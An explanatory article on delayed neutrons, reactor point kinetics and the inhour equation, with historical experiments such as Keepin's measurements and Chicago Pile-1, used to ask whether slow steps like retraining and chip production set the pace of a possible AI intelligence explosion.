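# Delayed neutrons, reactor control, and whether slow steps in AI research play the same part

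## Chain reactions, delayed neutrons and feedback in AI research

A delayed neutron emerges some time, usually seconds, after the nuclear fission that produced it. In a reactor that runs on uranium-235, fewer than one neutron in a hundred is delayed. Those few neutrons determine how fast the reactor's power can rise, and without them no operator could control it. Some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed that slow steps in AI development, such as training a new model or manufacturing chips, hold back self-improving AI in the same way. Both cases involve a feedback loop, a process whose output goes back in as input, and both depend on how long one trip around the loop takes.

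### Fission and the multiplication factor

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it becomes unstable uranium-236, which splits about 80 percent of the time, according to *The Fission Process and Heat Production*, a training text from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The split releases two or three new neutrons and heat, which a power plant uses to make steam. Each new neutron can split another nucleus, which releases more neutrons, and so on, in a process called a chain reaction.

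More than half of the new neutrons cause no further fission. A worked example in the US Department of Energy course text *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)* starts with 1,000 neutrons. While still moving fast, they split a few nuclei, which raises the number to 1,040. Then 240 leak out of the core, nuclei capture 180 as the neutrons slow down, and materials other than fuel absorb 125. The fuel absorbs the remaining 495, and the fissions that follow release 1,000 new neutrons, so the next generation starts with the same number as the last.

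Physicists describe this balance with the multiplication factor, k, which is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. In the example, k is exactly 1. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1. The growth compounds. DOE calculates that with k at 1.002, 1,000 neutrons become 1,105 after 50 generations. Reactivity, which equals (k − 1)/k, measures the distance from exact balance. It is positive in a growing reaction and negative in a shrinking one. For k very close to 1, reactivity is almost the same as k − 1, so a k of 1.001 corresponds to a reactivity of just under 0.001.

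A reactor is "critical" when k equals 1, meaning that each fission leads to one more and power stays level. A power station has to be critical to produce a steady output, so the word does not signal an emergency as it does in everyday speech. The NRC's glossary entry *Criticality* and the European Nuclear Society both describe criticality as normal for an operating reactor. A reactor is subcritical when k is below 1 and supercritical when k is above 1. Being supercritical is not an emergency in itself either. To raise power, operators make the reactor slightly supercritical for a while and then bring k back to 1.

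They do this mainly with control rods, which contain material that absorbs neutrons. Pulling a rod out leaves more neutrons for the fuel and raises k, and pushing it in lowers k. In some reactors they also adjust the amount of boron, another absorber, in the cooling water. But k drifts even when nobody touches the controls. When the water warms up, it becomes less dense and slows neutrons less effectively, so more of them escape. Some of the fragments left by fission also absorb neutrons strongly. Because operators can't set k to exactly 1 and leave it there, it matters a great deal how fast power changes when k is slightly off.

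### Why a reactor ought to be uncontrollable

That speed depends on the generation time, which in a reactor is the very short time from one fission to the next. In most reactors, a newly released neutron first has to slow down, because uranium-235 absorbs slow neutrons far more readily than fast ones. It then drifts until a nucleus absorbs it. A training module from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimates that this drift takes about 60 millionths of a second, because a slow neutron moving at 2,200 metres per second covers an average of 13.2 centimetres before absorption. DOE's *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)* (1993), a handbook for the staff of nuclear facilities, gives a generation time of roughly 0.00001 to 0.0001 seconds for reactors of this kind.

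If a generation lasts 0.0001 seconds, the slow end of that range, and k rises to 1.001, each generation is only 0.1 percent larger than the one before. But there are 10,000 generations in a second, so the growth compounds to a factor of about 22,000 every second.

Engineers usually express the same thing as a reactor period, the time in which power grows by a factor of e, a mathematical constant of about 2.72. (A doubling takes about 0.7 of a period.) If every neutron arrived promptly, the period would be the generation time divided by the excess of k over 1:

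period = 0.0001 s ÷ 0.001 = 0.1 s

One second contains ten such periods, so power would grow by a factor of e¹⁰, which is again about 22,000. A reactor idling at one percent of full power would pass full power in less than half a second, when an operator would barely have noticed the needle move. Machinery would also be too slow, since the emergency insertion of control rods takes two to four seconds according to the NRC. After two seconds at this rate, power would in theory have multiplied by nearly 500 million, but heat would change or wreck the core long before then.

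An excess of 0.001 is modest. The IAEA module works through a case with k at 1.012 and a generation time of 60 millionths of a second, which gives a period of 0.005 seconds. The formula then gives growth by a factor of about 7 × 10<sup>86</sup> in one second. Such growth is physically impossible, so something else must limit it.

Yet people have run reactors for decades with ordinary motors moving the rods. The calculation must have left something out.

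### The neutrons that arrive late

It assumed that every neutron appears at the moment of fission. Over 99 percent of them do, within about a ten-trillionth of a second, and physicists call these prompt neutrons. The rest, called delayed neutrons, come from the fragments of the split nucleus, or fission products, many of which are radioactive. When certain fragments decay, the nucleus that remains has so much energy that it emits a neutron at once. Such a fragment is called a precursor, and all of the delay comes from the wait for it to decay. One precursor, bromine-87, has a half-life of about 55 seconds, meaning that half of any quantity of it decays in that time.

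Engineers commonly sort the many precursors into six groups with half-lives from 0.23 to 55.7 seconds. By DOE's figures, the average wait for uranium-235 is 12.5 seconds, more than 100,000 times the prompt generation time in the calculation above.

The delayed neutron fraction, written β (beta), is the share of all fission neutrons that are delayed. It depends on the fuel. For uranium-235 it is about 0.0065, or 0.65 percent. For plutonium-239 it is 0.0021, about a third as much, and for uranium-238 it is 0.0148.

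With k at 1.001, prompt neutrons alone would cause only about 0.9945 new fissions per fission, so the chain would die out without delayed neutrons. Power can rise only as precursors decay and release them. Waiting for these decays lengthens the average generation time to about 0.08 seconds in DOE's worked example, and the reactor period from a tenth of a second to roughly a minute.

A minute is ample time for an operator or a motor to respond, but delayed neutrons provide this protection only while reactivity stays below β. At β, prompt neutrons can sustain the chain reaction by themselves, and the reactor is prompt critical. Any further increase lets power grow on the prompt timescale, even though delayed neutrons are still arriving. Engineers measure reactivity in dollars, with one dollar equal to β, so a reactor at one dollar is exactly prompt critical. The IAEA's example with the enormous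 growth factor is at $1.71, taking β as 0.7 percent, so delayed neutrons could not have kept its growth slow.

Delayed neutrons set the pace of a reactor only while the chain reaction cannot sustain itself without them. A core well past prompt critical still produces them in the same proportion and with the same half-lives, but its power surges anyway.

### How AI can help to build AI

Modern AI systems are built on models, which are large networks of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight. To train a model, developers repeatedly run examples through it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work into stages. The first stage, pre-training, requires the most computing. In it, the model processes billions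 or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Post-training comes next and needs less computing power. Developers train the model further on selected material, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They can also improve a finished model without changing its weights, by letting it compute for longer before it answers or by adding scaffolding, which is software that lets the model use tools, keep notes and carry out plans. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 came increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger initial training runs.

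These stages differ in how quickly a good idea takes effect. If a researcher finds a better pre-training method, someone has to train a new model to benefit from it, because the weights of existing models are already set. That wait is the retraining delay. By contrast, researchers can use better scaffolding with the current model the day they finish writing it.

AI can contribute at most of these stages. It can write the code for an experiment, propose and test a change to a training algorithm, or produce artificial training data where human data is scarce or expensive. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". This makes a capable model much cheaper to produce, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation cannot directly push the best models further, because it requires a stronger model to begin with. A feedback loop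 can form only if the AI's work produces an AI that is better at this same work.

### The intelligence explosion

The idea of such a loop is older than any of these methods. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a lecture for IBM, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that people could put a capable enough machine to work designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow. The well-known form of the argument appears in his 1965 article, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind.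 Chalmers's philosophical analysis of the argument, *The Singularity*, describes the process as each generation of machines creating more intelligent ones.

Good called this machine "the last invention that man need ever make", a phrase that writers often quote without its ending. In the longer version, which Bookmate reproduces from a later book, Good adds that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

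Good's argument gives a reason to think that one improvement leads to another, much as a k above 1 means that each generation of fissions is larger than the last, but it doesn't specify how long each generation takes. His premises could all be true even if each machine took ten years to produce its successor, and the "explosion" would then be fairly slow. The research group Forethought reserves the term for cases where the loop makes AI progress very fast, and its *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) breaks the process into parts with different delays.

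In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms and training methods that produce better AI, using existing chips. Forethought estimated that the main delay in this loop, training a new leading model, lasts about three months, and noted that fine-tuning and other post-training work takes much less time. In the hardware loop, AI improves the design or production of the chips themselves. The delays in this loop are longer because factories need many months to adopt a better design and produce a stock of new chips, and building a new factory takes years. Forethought gave these delays as a reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion would be extremely sudden, but allowed that AI might shorten them.

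Growth can be slow even when the delay is short, because improvements tend to become harder to find. The usual measure of this is the returns to software research, meaning the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If AI does all the research and the returns are above 1, each doubling of research input more than doubles what the AI can put into the next round, and progress speeds up unless something else limits it. If the returns are below 1, progress slows after the initial boost from automation. This threshold resembles the one at k = 1, but returns and k are different quantities. A reactor's power grows at a steady percentage rate when k is fixed just above 1, whereas returns above 1 would make the percentage growth rate of software efficiency rise.

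A list of delays is not enough to determine how fast AI could improve itself. Training runs and chip factories are slow, but so is the decay of precursors in a prompt critical reactor, where the chain reaction grows without waiting for delayed neutrons. If quick improvements to post-training, scaffolding and code could sustain AI's self-improvement by themselves, the slow steps would add to the growth without setting its pace. If the quick improvements ran out and each further advance required a new training run or a new generation of chips, the slow steps would set the pace, as delayed neutrons do in an ordinary power station. Estimating the pace therefore requires knowing which steps in AI development are slow and whether self-improvement needs them in order to grow.

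## The equations that link delayed neutrons to the pace of growth

Two short equations are enough to work out when the slow step sets the pace in a reactor. Physicists call them the point kinetics equations because they treat the whole core as a single point and follow only how its contents change over time. One tracks the free neutrons in the core, and the other tracks the precursors.

### Keeping count of neutrons and precursors

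The simplest version puts all precursors into one group with a single average wait. Let n be the number of free neutrons and C the number of precursors. Their rates of change per second are:

dn/dt = (ρ − β)n/Λ + λC

dC/dt = βn/Λ − λC

Here ρ (rho) is the reactivity, β is the delayed neutron fraction, and Λ (capital lambda) is the generation time of prompt neutrons. λ (small lambda) is the decay constant, the fraction of precursors that decays each second, which equals one divided by the average wait. The training text *Supplement to Chapter 8 of Reactor Theory Fundamentals* (2004) uses an average wait of 12.5 seconds, so its λ is 0.08 per second.

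In one generation time, a chain reaction with reactivity ρ adds ρn neutrons to the n already there. But a fraction β of the new neutrons is delayed, so the immediate gain is only (ρ − β)n. Dividing by the generation time Λ gives the gain per second. In normal operation ρ is smaller than β, so this gain is negative and prompt neutrons alone cannot sustain the reaction. The term λC adds the delayed neutrons that make up for this loss, since each precursor releases one neutron when it decays. In the equation for precursors, fission creates βn/Λ precursors each second and decay removes λC.

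C includes only nuclei that will release a neutron. Bromine-87, for example, does so in 2.6 percent of its decays, according to Aste (2015), *Die kontrollierte Kettenreaktion (The controlled nuclear chain reaction)*, an introduction from the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. C therefore excludes the other 97 percent of bromine-87 nuclei.

In an exactly critical core with β = 0.0065, λ = 0.08 per second and Λ = 0.0001 seconds, ρ is zero and the prompt neutrons fall short by β/Λ, or 65 neutrons per second for every free neutron in the core. The precursors must make up this shortfall. Since 8 percent of them decay each second, there must be about 810 precursors for every free neutron. This large stock makes a reactor slow to respond because it takes many seconds to grow or shrink noticeably, even though the number of free neutrons can change in a fraction of a second.

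### The prompt jump

Suppose an operator suddenly raises the reactivity of this core from 0 to 0.001. The shortfall of prompt neutrons drops from 65 to 55 per second for each free neutron. For the moment, though, the precursors go on supplying neutrons at the old rate. Supply now exceeds the shortfall, so the number of free neutrons rises until the two match again, at 65/55 or about 1.18 times the original number. Engineers call this rapid rise the prompt jump. Its size is:

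prompt jump = β/(β − ρ)

The jump is nearly complete within a tenth of a second, because the gap closes by a factor of e every 0.018 seconds.

The jump stops at 1.18 because the chains of prompt fissions are still finite. When a delayed neutron causes a fission, the prompt neutrons from that fission cause more, but each generation is slightly smaller than the one before. In the critical core, each prompt generation is 0.9935 times the size of the last, so a chain averages 1/(1 − 0.9935), or about 154, fissions before it dies out. Raising the reactivity to 0.001 lengthens the average chain to about 182 fissions. Every delayed neutron now leads to 18 percent more fissions, so power rises by the same amount.

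A much slower rise follows the jump. With 18 percent more fissions, the core creates precursors 18 percent faster than they decay. Since 8 percent of the precursors decay each second, their number grows by 18 percent of 8 percent, or about 1.45 percent per second. The added precursors release more delayed neutrons, which cause more fissions, and those fissions create still more precursors. The number of neutrons grows at the same rate as the number of precursors, and both increase by a factor of e in about 69 seconds.

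Aste gives a formula for the whole course of events, which for this core becomes:

n(t) = n(0) × [1.18 e<sup>t/69</sup> − 0.18 e<sup>−t/0.018</sup>]

where t is in seconds. The part with 0.018 disappears almost immediately and leaves the slow exponential growth. After one minute, power is about 2.8 times its original level.

### The inhour equation

The same reasoning gives the growth rate at any reactivity. Once the jump is over, neutrons and precursors grow at the same percentage rate, so both are proportional to e<sup>ωt</sup>. Here ω (omega) is the growth rate per second, and 1/ω is the reactor period. The rate of change of C is then ωC, and the equation for precursors becomes:

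ωC = βn/Λ − λC

which means that

C = βn/[Λ(ω + λ)]

Putting this value of C into the equation for neutrons, and dividing by n, gives:

ω = (ρ − β)/Λ + λβ/[Λ(ω + λ)]

Multiplying by Λ and collecting the terms that contain β leads to:

ρ = ωΛ + ωβ/(ω + λ)

Physicists call this the inhour equation, after "inverse hour", a unit that dates from the first reactor experiments. One inhour is the reactivity at which the number of neutrons grows by a factor of e in an hour, and Aste calculates it as about 0.000023.

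The equation divides the reactivity into two parts. The prompt part, ωΛ, is the reactivity that growth at rate ω would require if every neutron were prompt. The delay part, ωβ/(ω + λ), is the additional reactivity required because some neutrons are late. Delayed neutrons that arrive now come from fissions several seconds ago, when the population was smaller, so there are fewer of them than the current population would produce, and extra reactivity has to make up the difference.

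In the core with a reactivity of 0.001, growth is slow because the delay part accounts for more than 99.8 percent of the total, leaving less than 0.2 percent for the prompt part.

But the delay part can never exceed β, because the fraction ω/(ω + λ) is less than 1 however large ω becomes. The prompt part, ωΛ, must balance any reactivity above β. Because Λ is so small, even a little extra reactivity requires a very large ω.

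The inhour equation makes it easy to calculate reactivity from a known period, and engineers use it this way to measure how much a control rod affects reactivity. *Observations Regarding the Construction of Multipoint Kinetics Models from Observational Data* (Howey, Valocchi and Price, 2026) describes the procedure, in which operators start with a critical reactor at low power, withdraw a rod to make it slightly supercritical, and then measure the period. Calculating the period from the reactivity is harder, because it requires solving a quadratic equation for one group of precursors and using a numerical method for six.

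### From slow growth to fast growth

The table gives the period of the example core at six reactivities, first with Λ at 0.0001 seconds and then with Λ a thousand times shorter. *A Taylor series solution of the reactor point kinetics equations* (McMahon and Pierson, 2010) uses the shorter value for a fast reactor, in which neutrons cause fission without first slowing down. Real fast reactors often run on plutonium, which has a smaller β, but keeping β the same shows the effect of Λ alone. The last column shows the result of replacing the inhour equation with a single average generation time for all neutrons.

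| Reactivity | In dollars | Period with Λ = 0.0001 s | Period with Λ = 0.0000001 s | Period from an average generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $0.15 | 69 s | 69 s | 81 s |
| 0.003 | $0.46 | 15 s | 15 s | 27 s |
| 0.006 | $0.92 | 1.2 s | 1.0 s | 14 s |
| 0.0065 | $1.00 | 0.45 s | 0.014 s | 13 s |
| 0.007 | $1.08 | 0.17 s | 0.0002 s | 12 s |
| 0.0075 | $1.15 | 0.095 s | 0.0001 s | 11 s |

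At a reactivity of 0.001, making the prompt generation a thousand times shorter changes the period by about 0.2 percent. The prompt jump remains a factor of 1.18, although it takes millionths of a second instead of hundredths. After the jump, the decay of the precursors still limits the pace of growth. At 0.0075, the same change cuts the period almost a thousandfold, from 0.095 seconds to 0.0001 seconds.

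McMahon and Pierson calculated a case that shows how slowly the number of neutrons in a fast reactor can grow below prompt critical. They took a core with a prompt generation time Λ of 0.0000001 seconds, or ten million generations per second, and varied its reactivity in a wave that peaked at 68 cents. The number of neutrons still took about 39 seconds to peak at 61 times its starting value.

Course notes by Garland, in *Reactor Physics*, divide the dollar into 100 cents and give its Canadian equivalent for uranium-235 as 6.5 milli-k. An advantage of dollars is that they make different fuels comparable. Well below prompt critical, ωΛ is negligible, and the inhour equation simplifies to:

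period ≈ (β − ρ)/(λρ)

If r is the reactivity in dollars, the period is (1 − r)/(λr) and the prompt jump is 1/(1 − r). Neither formula contains β, so a core at 15 cents behaves much the same whatever its fuel, as long as the precursors decay at similar rates. But a plutonium-239 core, whose β is 0.0021, reaches 15 cents at a reactivity of only about 0.0003. A reactivity of 0.001 would put it at 48 cents, with a period of about 14 seconds instead of 69.

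*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026) describes a computer model of a research reactor in which forecasts must satisfy k − 1 < β, which keeps them below one dollar of reactivity.

### Why the change is steep but has no break

The period changes smoothly as reactivity passes through one dollar. As reactivity approaches β, the delay part of the inhour equation nears its upper limit, and the prompt part accounts for a growing share of each further increase. At a reactivity of 0.0065, the delay part is about 0.0063 and the prompt part about 0.0002. At 0.0075, the delay part has risen only to about 0.0064, while the prompt part is above 0.001.

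The period falls steeply near prompt critical because the average wait for a delayed neutron is 125,000 times the prompt generation time in the original core, and growth passes from the slow timescale to the fast one over a narrow range of reactivity. Aste's derivation shows that the simple formula for the period holds when 4λρΛ is much smaller than (β − ρ)². The two are equal about 7 cents from prompt critical if the prompt generation time, Λ, is 0.0001 seconds, but only about 0.2 cents away if it is 0.0000001 seconds. A shorter prompt generation time therefore makes the transition sharper and growth beyond it faster. Between 92 cents and $1.08, the period falls about sevenfold in the original core and about 5,000-fold in the core with the shorter generation time.

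At exactly one dollar of reactivity, the period depends on both the prompt and delayed timescales. It is close to the square root of Λ/(λβ), so reducing Λ a thousandfold shortens the period by a factor of about 32.

### The trouble with an average generation time

A common explanation of reactor control, including the DOE example that gives 0.08 seconds, averages the generation times of all neutrons. In the example core, most neutrons take 0.0001 seconds, and 0.65 percent of them take about 12.5 seconds longer, so the average is:

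Λ + β/λ = 0.0001 + 0.0065/0.08 ≈ 0.081 seconds

Dividing the average by a reactivity of 0.001 gives a period of 81 seconds, which is 18 percent longer than the correct 69 seconds but good enough for a rough estimate. But at 0.0075, the average gives 11 seconds when the true period is under a tenth of a second. For the core with the shorter prompt generation time, the estimate is wrong by a factor of about 100,000.

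Averaging goes wrong because it gives a delayed neutron the same weight as a prompt one. In a growing population, delayed neutrons come from earlier fissions, when the fission rate was lower, so they make up a smaller share of the current total than β. The inhour equation accounts for this by multiplying their contribution by λ/(ω + λ). With a period of 69 seconds, delayed neutrons contribute 85 percent of what they would in a steady reactor. At prompt critical they contribute about 3 percent, and at a reactivity of 0.0075 less than 1 percent. The average still includes their full 12.5-second delay at these higher reactivities, even though the reaction hardly depends on them.

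Using an average generation time always makes growth look slower than it is. Aste proves that in a supercritical reactor the true period lies between Λ/ρ, the value for prompt neutrons alone, and the value that averaging gives. At a reactivity of 0.001, those limits are 0.1 and 81 seconds. The average therefore gives an upper limit on the period, which is the wrong limit to rely on for safety.

The *Supplement to Chapter 8 of Reactor Theory Fundamentals* warns against averaging prompt and delayed neutrons together when analysing upsets that add reactivity of 0.002 or 0.003, and recommends treating them as separate populations. With the supplement's β of 0.00582, averaging would overstate the period by a factor of about 1.5 at 0.002 and 2.1 at 0.003, even though both reactivities are well below one dollar.

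### What six groups of precursors change

A single group with an average wait is itself a simplification of the usual six groups. Each of the six has its own β and λ and its own equation. The inhour equation keeps its form, but the delay part becomes a sum:

ρ = ωΛ + Σ ωβ<sub>i</sub>/(ω + λ<sub>i</sub>)

Each term in the sum stands for one group. Garland shows that the equation has seven solutions for ω at any given reactivity. When the reactivity is positive, only one solution is positive. The other six describe changes that die away after the reactivity shifts, so the core settles into growth at a single rate.

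Using the six-group data for uranium-235 that Aste lists shortens every period in the example. With β and Λ unchanged, the period falls from 69 to about 55 seconds at a reactivity of 0.001, from 15 to about 7 seconds at 0.003, from 0.45 to 0.22 seconds at prompt critical, and from 0.095 to 0.083 seconds at 0.0075. The one-group model is therefore fairly accurate for slow growth and for growth well above prompt critical, but it can be wrong by a factor of two or more in between.

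No single decay constant λ is right for both slow and fast growth, because each precursor group's contribution depends on how fast the neutron population grows. When growth is slow, even bromine-87 releases its neutrons before the population has changed much, and an average wait of about 13 seconds describes the precursors well. When growth is fast, the neutrons from bromine-87 arrive too late to contribute much, and most of the delayed contribution comes from precursors that decay within a second or two. Aste replaces the average decay constant of about 0.08 per second with 0.407 per second to estimate the period at prompt critical.

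The one-group and six-group models also differ greatly when operators shut a reactor down. Suddenly reducing the reactivity of the example core by 0.03 causes a prompt drop to about 18 percent of the original power. With a single group, power could then fall by a factor of e roughly every 12 to 15 seconds. With six groups, the short-lived precursors decay first and leave bromine-87, so after a few minutes the number of neutrons falls by a factor of e only about every 80 seconds.

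McMahon and Pierson solved the six-group equations for sudden increases in reactivity below, at and above one dollar, in a core with β = 0.007 and Λ = 0.00002 seconds. At a reactivity of 0.003, the number of neutrons reached 2.2 times its original value after one second and 28 times after 20 seconds. At 0.007, where this core is exactly prompt critical, the number grew about 5,300-fold in half a second. At 0.008, it grew by a factor of 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> in the same time.

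Three methods of calculation agree on the result for a reactivity of 0.008, but it contradicts an earlier paper by Kinard and Allen, which gave growth of only about 1,400-fold in half a second. McMahon and Pierson's figure is more plausible because growth in the same core is 5,300-fold at a reactivity of 0.007, and raising the reactivity cannot slow it.

Six is a convenient number of groups and has no special physical meaning. Uranium-235 has about 270 precursors, according to Romero Barrientos's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Time-dependent Monte Carlo in fissile systems with beta-delayed neutron precursors*. In the thesis's simulations of individual precursor decay, the combined activity of 50 precursors matched that of six groups over time. Some nuclear databases use eight groups instead.

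### What delay can and cannot do

Delay changes how fast a chain reaction grows, but it never decides whether the reaction grows. Adding the two point kinetics equations makes this clear:

d(n + C)/dt = ρn/Λ

The terms βn/Λ and λC cancel because a precursor only stores a neutron for a while. The combined number of neutrons and precursors rises if ρ is positive and falls if ρ is negative, however long the precursors take to decay.

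If the average wait in the example core were 125 seconds instead of 12.5, a reactivity of 0.001 would give a period of about 690 seconds instead of 69. The core would take ten times as long to reach any given power, but would still get there unless something reduced the reactivity. The outcome would differ only if the precursors never decayed. The delayed neutrons would then be lost, and growth would require a reactivity above β.

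Delayed neutrons set the pace of growth only while prompt neutrons alone cannot sustain the chain reaction. At a reactivity of 0.0075, making the delay ten times as long lengthens the period from 0.095 to about 0.1 seconds, or roughly 4 percent. The prompt chains no longer die out at that reactivity, so they do not need delayed neutrons to restart them. The period depends strongly on λ and hardly at all on Λ below prompt critical, and the reverse is true well above it.

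The share of neutrons that are delayed, β, therefore determines how much reactivity a core can have before prompt neutrons alone can sustain the chain reaction, while the length of the delay determines how quickly power grows below that threshold. If the delayed neutrons took an hour to arrive, growth below one dollar would be extremely slow, but one dollar would still be a reactivity of 0.0065 because β would be unchanged.

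### Limits of the model

The point kinetics equations assume that the neutrons keep the same pattern across the core while their total number changes. Romero Barrientos derives the equations from the full theory of how neutrons move, using this assumption to remove position from the problem. The derivation also replaces the delayed neutron fraction with an "effective" one, which gives more weight to neutrons that are more likely to cause fission. Delayed neutrons start out slower than prompt neutrons, so fewer of them escape from a small core, and each one can get slightly more weight.

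A real control rod acts first on one part of the core. Howey and colleagues study models that divide the core into several regions, each with its own neutron count. In their example of a sodium-cooled fast reactor with three regions, a neutron in one region leads on average to about 0.94 next-generation neutrons in that region and about 0.03 or 0.04 in each of the others. Moving a rod in one region shifts the pattern of neutrons across the core, and the prompt jump can differ from the β/(β − ρ) that the point model predicts.

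This matters more when the core's power is growing faster. Aste estimates that an uneven distribution of neutrons takes about 0.1 seconds to even out over 4 metres. That is short compared with a period of 69 seconds, so the point model works well there, but it is about as long as the period at a reactivity of 0.0075. The figures above one dollar are therefore less reliable for a large power reactor than for a small core, though they still show how much faster growth becomes.

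The equations also treat reactivity as fixed. This is reasonable at very low power, when fission produces too little heat to affect the core. At higher power, heat changes the reactivity, and in most reactors lowers it. Without that feedback, the number of neutrons grows without limit. In McMahon and Pierson's calculation, it increases by a factor of 5 × 10<sup>46</sup> after two seconds at a reactivity of 0.008.

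## Experiments that counted delayed neutrons and tested reactors past prompt criticality

Roberts, Meyer and Wang reported delayed neutrons in 1939, shortly after the discovery of fission. Uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons kept emitting neutrons after the bombardment stopped, at a rate that halved every 12.5 ± 3 seconds. At first it was unclear whether the fission products were emitting these neutrons themselves or emitting gamma rays that knocked neutrons out of other nuclei. *Delayed Neutrons from Fissionable Isotopes of Uranium, Plutonium, and Thorium* (Keepin, Wimett and Zeigler, 1957) reports that further measurements quickly ruled out the gamma rays. Two months later, Niels Bohr and John Wheeler published a theory of the nucleus that explained how a fission product could emit a neutron.

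### Counting the late neutrons

By the early 1950s, physicists knew the longer-lived precursors well enough to predict the behaviour of slow reactors with little spare reactivity. They knew much less about the precursors that decay within a second, which matter most close to prompt criticality. Keepin and colleagues set out to measure these at Los Alamos in 1954.

Their neutron source was Godiva, a bare assembly of uranium-235 metal that they operated from a quarter of a mile away. They placed a sample of two to five grams inside it, exposed the sample to neutrons, and used compressed air to shoot it through a tube to a shielded counter. Some precursors have half-lives of less than 0.2 seconds, so the sample had to arrive quickly and stop without bouncing. A short length of window-sash cord made the best brake.

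The team made about 1,000 of these runs, some with a long exposure and others with a burst of less than a quarter of a millisecond. A long exposure builds up many slow-decaying precursors, which makes them easy to measure. The fast-decaying ones are much more prominent in the first moments of counting after a short burst. The counter then recorded the fading signal for 500 seconds, in intervals that lengthened from a thousandth of a second to ten seconds.

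To analyse the signal, a computer searched for the set of half-lives whose combined decay best matched the counts. With five groups of precursors, the calculation did not settle on a satisfactory answer. With seven, the extra group came out no different from zero. Six groups gave the best match, with half-lives for uranium-235 of 54.5, 21.8, 6.0, 2.2, 0.50 and 0.18 seconds. The 2.2-second group supplied about 41 percent of the delayed neutrons. Together the groups give an average wait of about 12.7 seconds. (The agreement with the 12.5 seconds of 1939 is a coincidence, because that figure was a half-life and corresponds to an average wait of 18 seconds.)

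Finding β also required the number of fissions in each sample. Keepin and colleagues separated out one fission product, molybdenum-99, and measured its radioactivity. They then divided the delayed neutrons per fission by the average number of all neutrons per fission. Their results for fission by fast neutrons were:

| Nucleus | Delayed neutrons per 100 fissions | All neutrons per fission | β |
|---|---|---|---|
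| Plutonium-239 | 0.63 | 3.01 | 0.0021 |
| Uranium-233 | 0.70 | 2.63 | 0.0027 |
| Uranium-235 | 1.65 | 2.56 | 0.0065 |
| Uranium-238 | 4.12 | 2.62 | 0.0157 |
| Thorium-232 | 4.96 | about 2.3 | about 0.022 |

The uncertainty for uranium-235 was about 5 percent. Slow neutrons gave almost the same yields as fast ones in the three nuclei the team tested with both. The half-lives varied little between nuclei, though the yields differed by a factor of almost eight. Fuels therefore differ much more in β than in the length of the delay.

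Two checks on whole assemblies supported the results from small samples. In one, physicists measured how much extra uranium took Godiva from critical to prompt critical, and converted that mass into a reactivity. That reactivity implied 1.64 delayed neutrons per 100 fissions, compared with 1.65 from direct counting. In the other, they set Godiva at a series of reactivities and timed how quickly its neutron population grew. The measured periods followed the inhour equation closely, including just below prompt critical. A similar check on Jezebel, an assembly of plutonium metal, also agreed well, but only for periods between 5 and 200 seconds.

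Later work has changed the grouping more than the basic picture. The IAEA lists Keepin's groups alongside a scheme that Spriggs, Campbell and Piksaikin proposed in 1999, which uses the same half-lives for every fuel. One set of equations can therefore cover a core that contains both uranium and plutonium. *Development of a Reference Database for Beta-Delayed Neutron Emission* (2021) draws on two decades of new measurements of individual precursors. Its compilers tested these data against the total yields measured in experiments like Keepin's.

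A reactor's effective delayed neutron fraction differs somewhat from the β of its fuel. Alger, Mayo and Mueller measured effective fractions of 0.0082, 0.0086 and 0.0090 in three small NASA reactors fuelled by a uranium compound dissolved in water. These are 28 to 41 percent above the 0.0064 that Keepin and colleagues found for uranium-235 with slow neutrons. The effective fraction is higher because a smaller share of delayed neutrons than of prompt ones escapes from a small core. It was highest in the solution with the least hydrogen per uranium atom, but the error ranges overlap, so the trend is uncertain.

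### The first reactor, timed

Chicago Pile-1, the first reactor, started up on 2 December 1942 in a racquets court at the University of Chicago. The physicist Enrico Fermi led the project. The reactor was a stack of graphite blocks and lumps of uranium, with cadmium strips to absorb neutrons. Its first run provided the first measurement of how slowly power rises in a supercritical reactor.

*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to a book about the dangers of advanced AI, gives a widely repeated version of the story. Fermi raised k to 1.0006, and the radioactivity then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing about 16,000-fold. The k of 1.0006 comes from Fermi's own report, but the rest needs correcting.

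Fermi's *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952) gives k as about 1.0006 with all the cadmium out of the pile, when the intensity of the reaction doubled roughly every minute. It also gives a "relaxation time", or reactor period, of about two minutes, which corresponds to doubling every 83 seconds. Someone may have mistaken the two-minute period for a doubling time.

An independent calculation with the inhour equation agrees with both of Fermi's rounded figures. It assumes Keepin's six groups of delayed neutrons, a β of 0.0065 and a prompt generation time of about a thousandth of a second, which is typical of a large graphite pile. A k of 1.0006 then gives a period of about 108 seconds and a doubling time of about 75 seconds. Doubling every two minutes would need a k of only about 1.0004.

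The 28 minutes come from a narrative in the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), in which George Weil pulled out the control rod at 3:25 p.m. and Fermi ended the run at 3:53. But a footnote gives 3:36 as the accepted official time, which would make the run 17 minutes long. Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015) reports that the pile was critical for only 4.5 minutes, at about half a watt.

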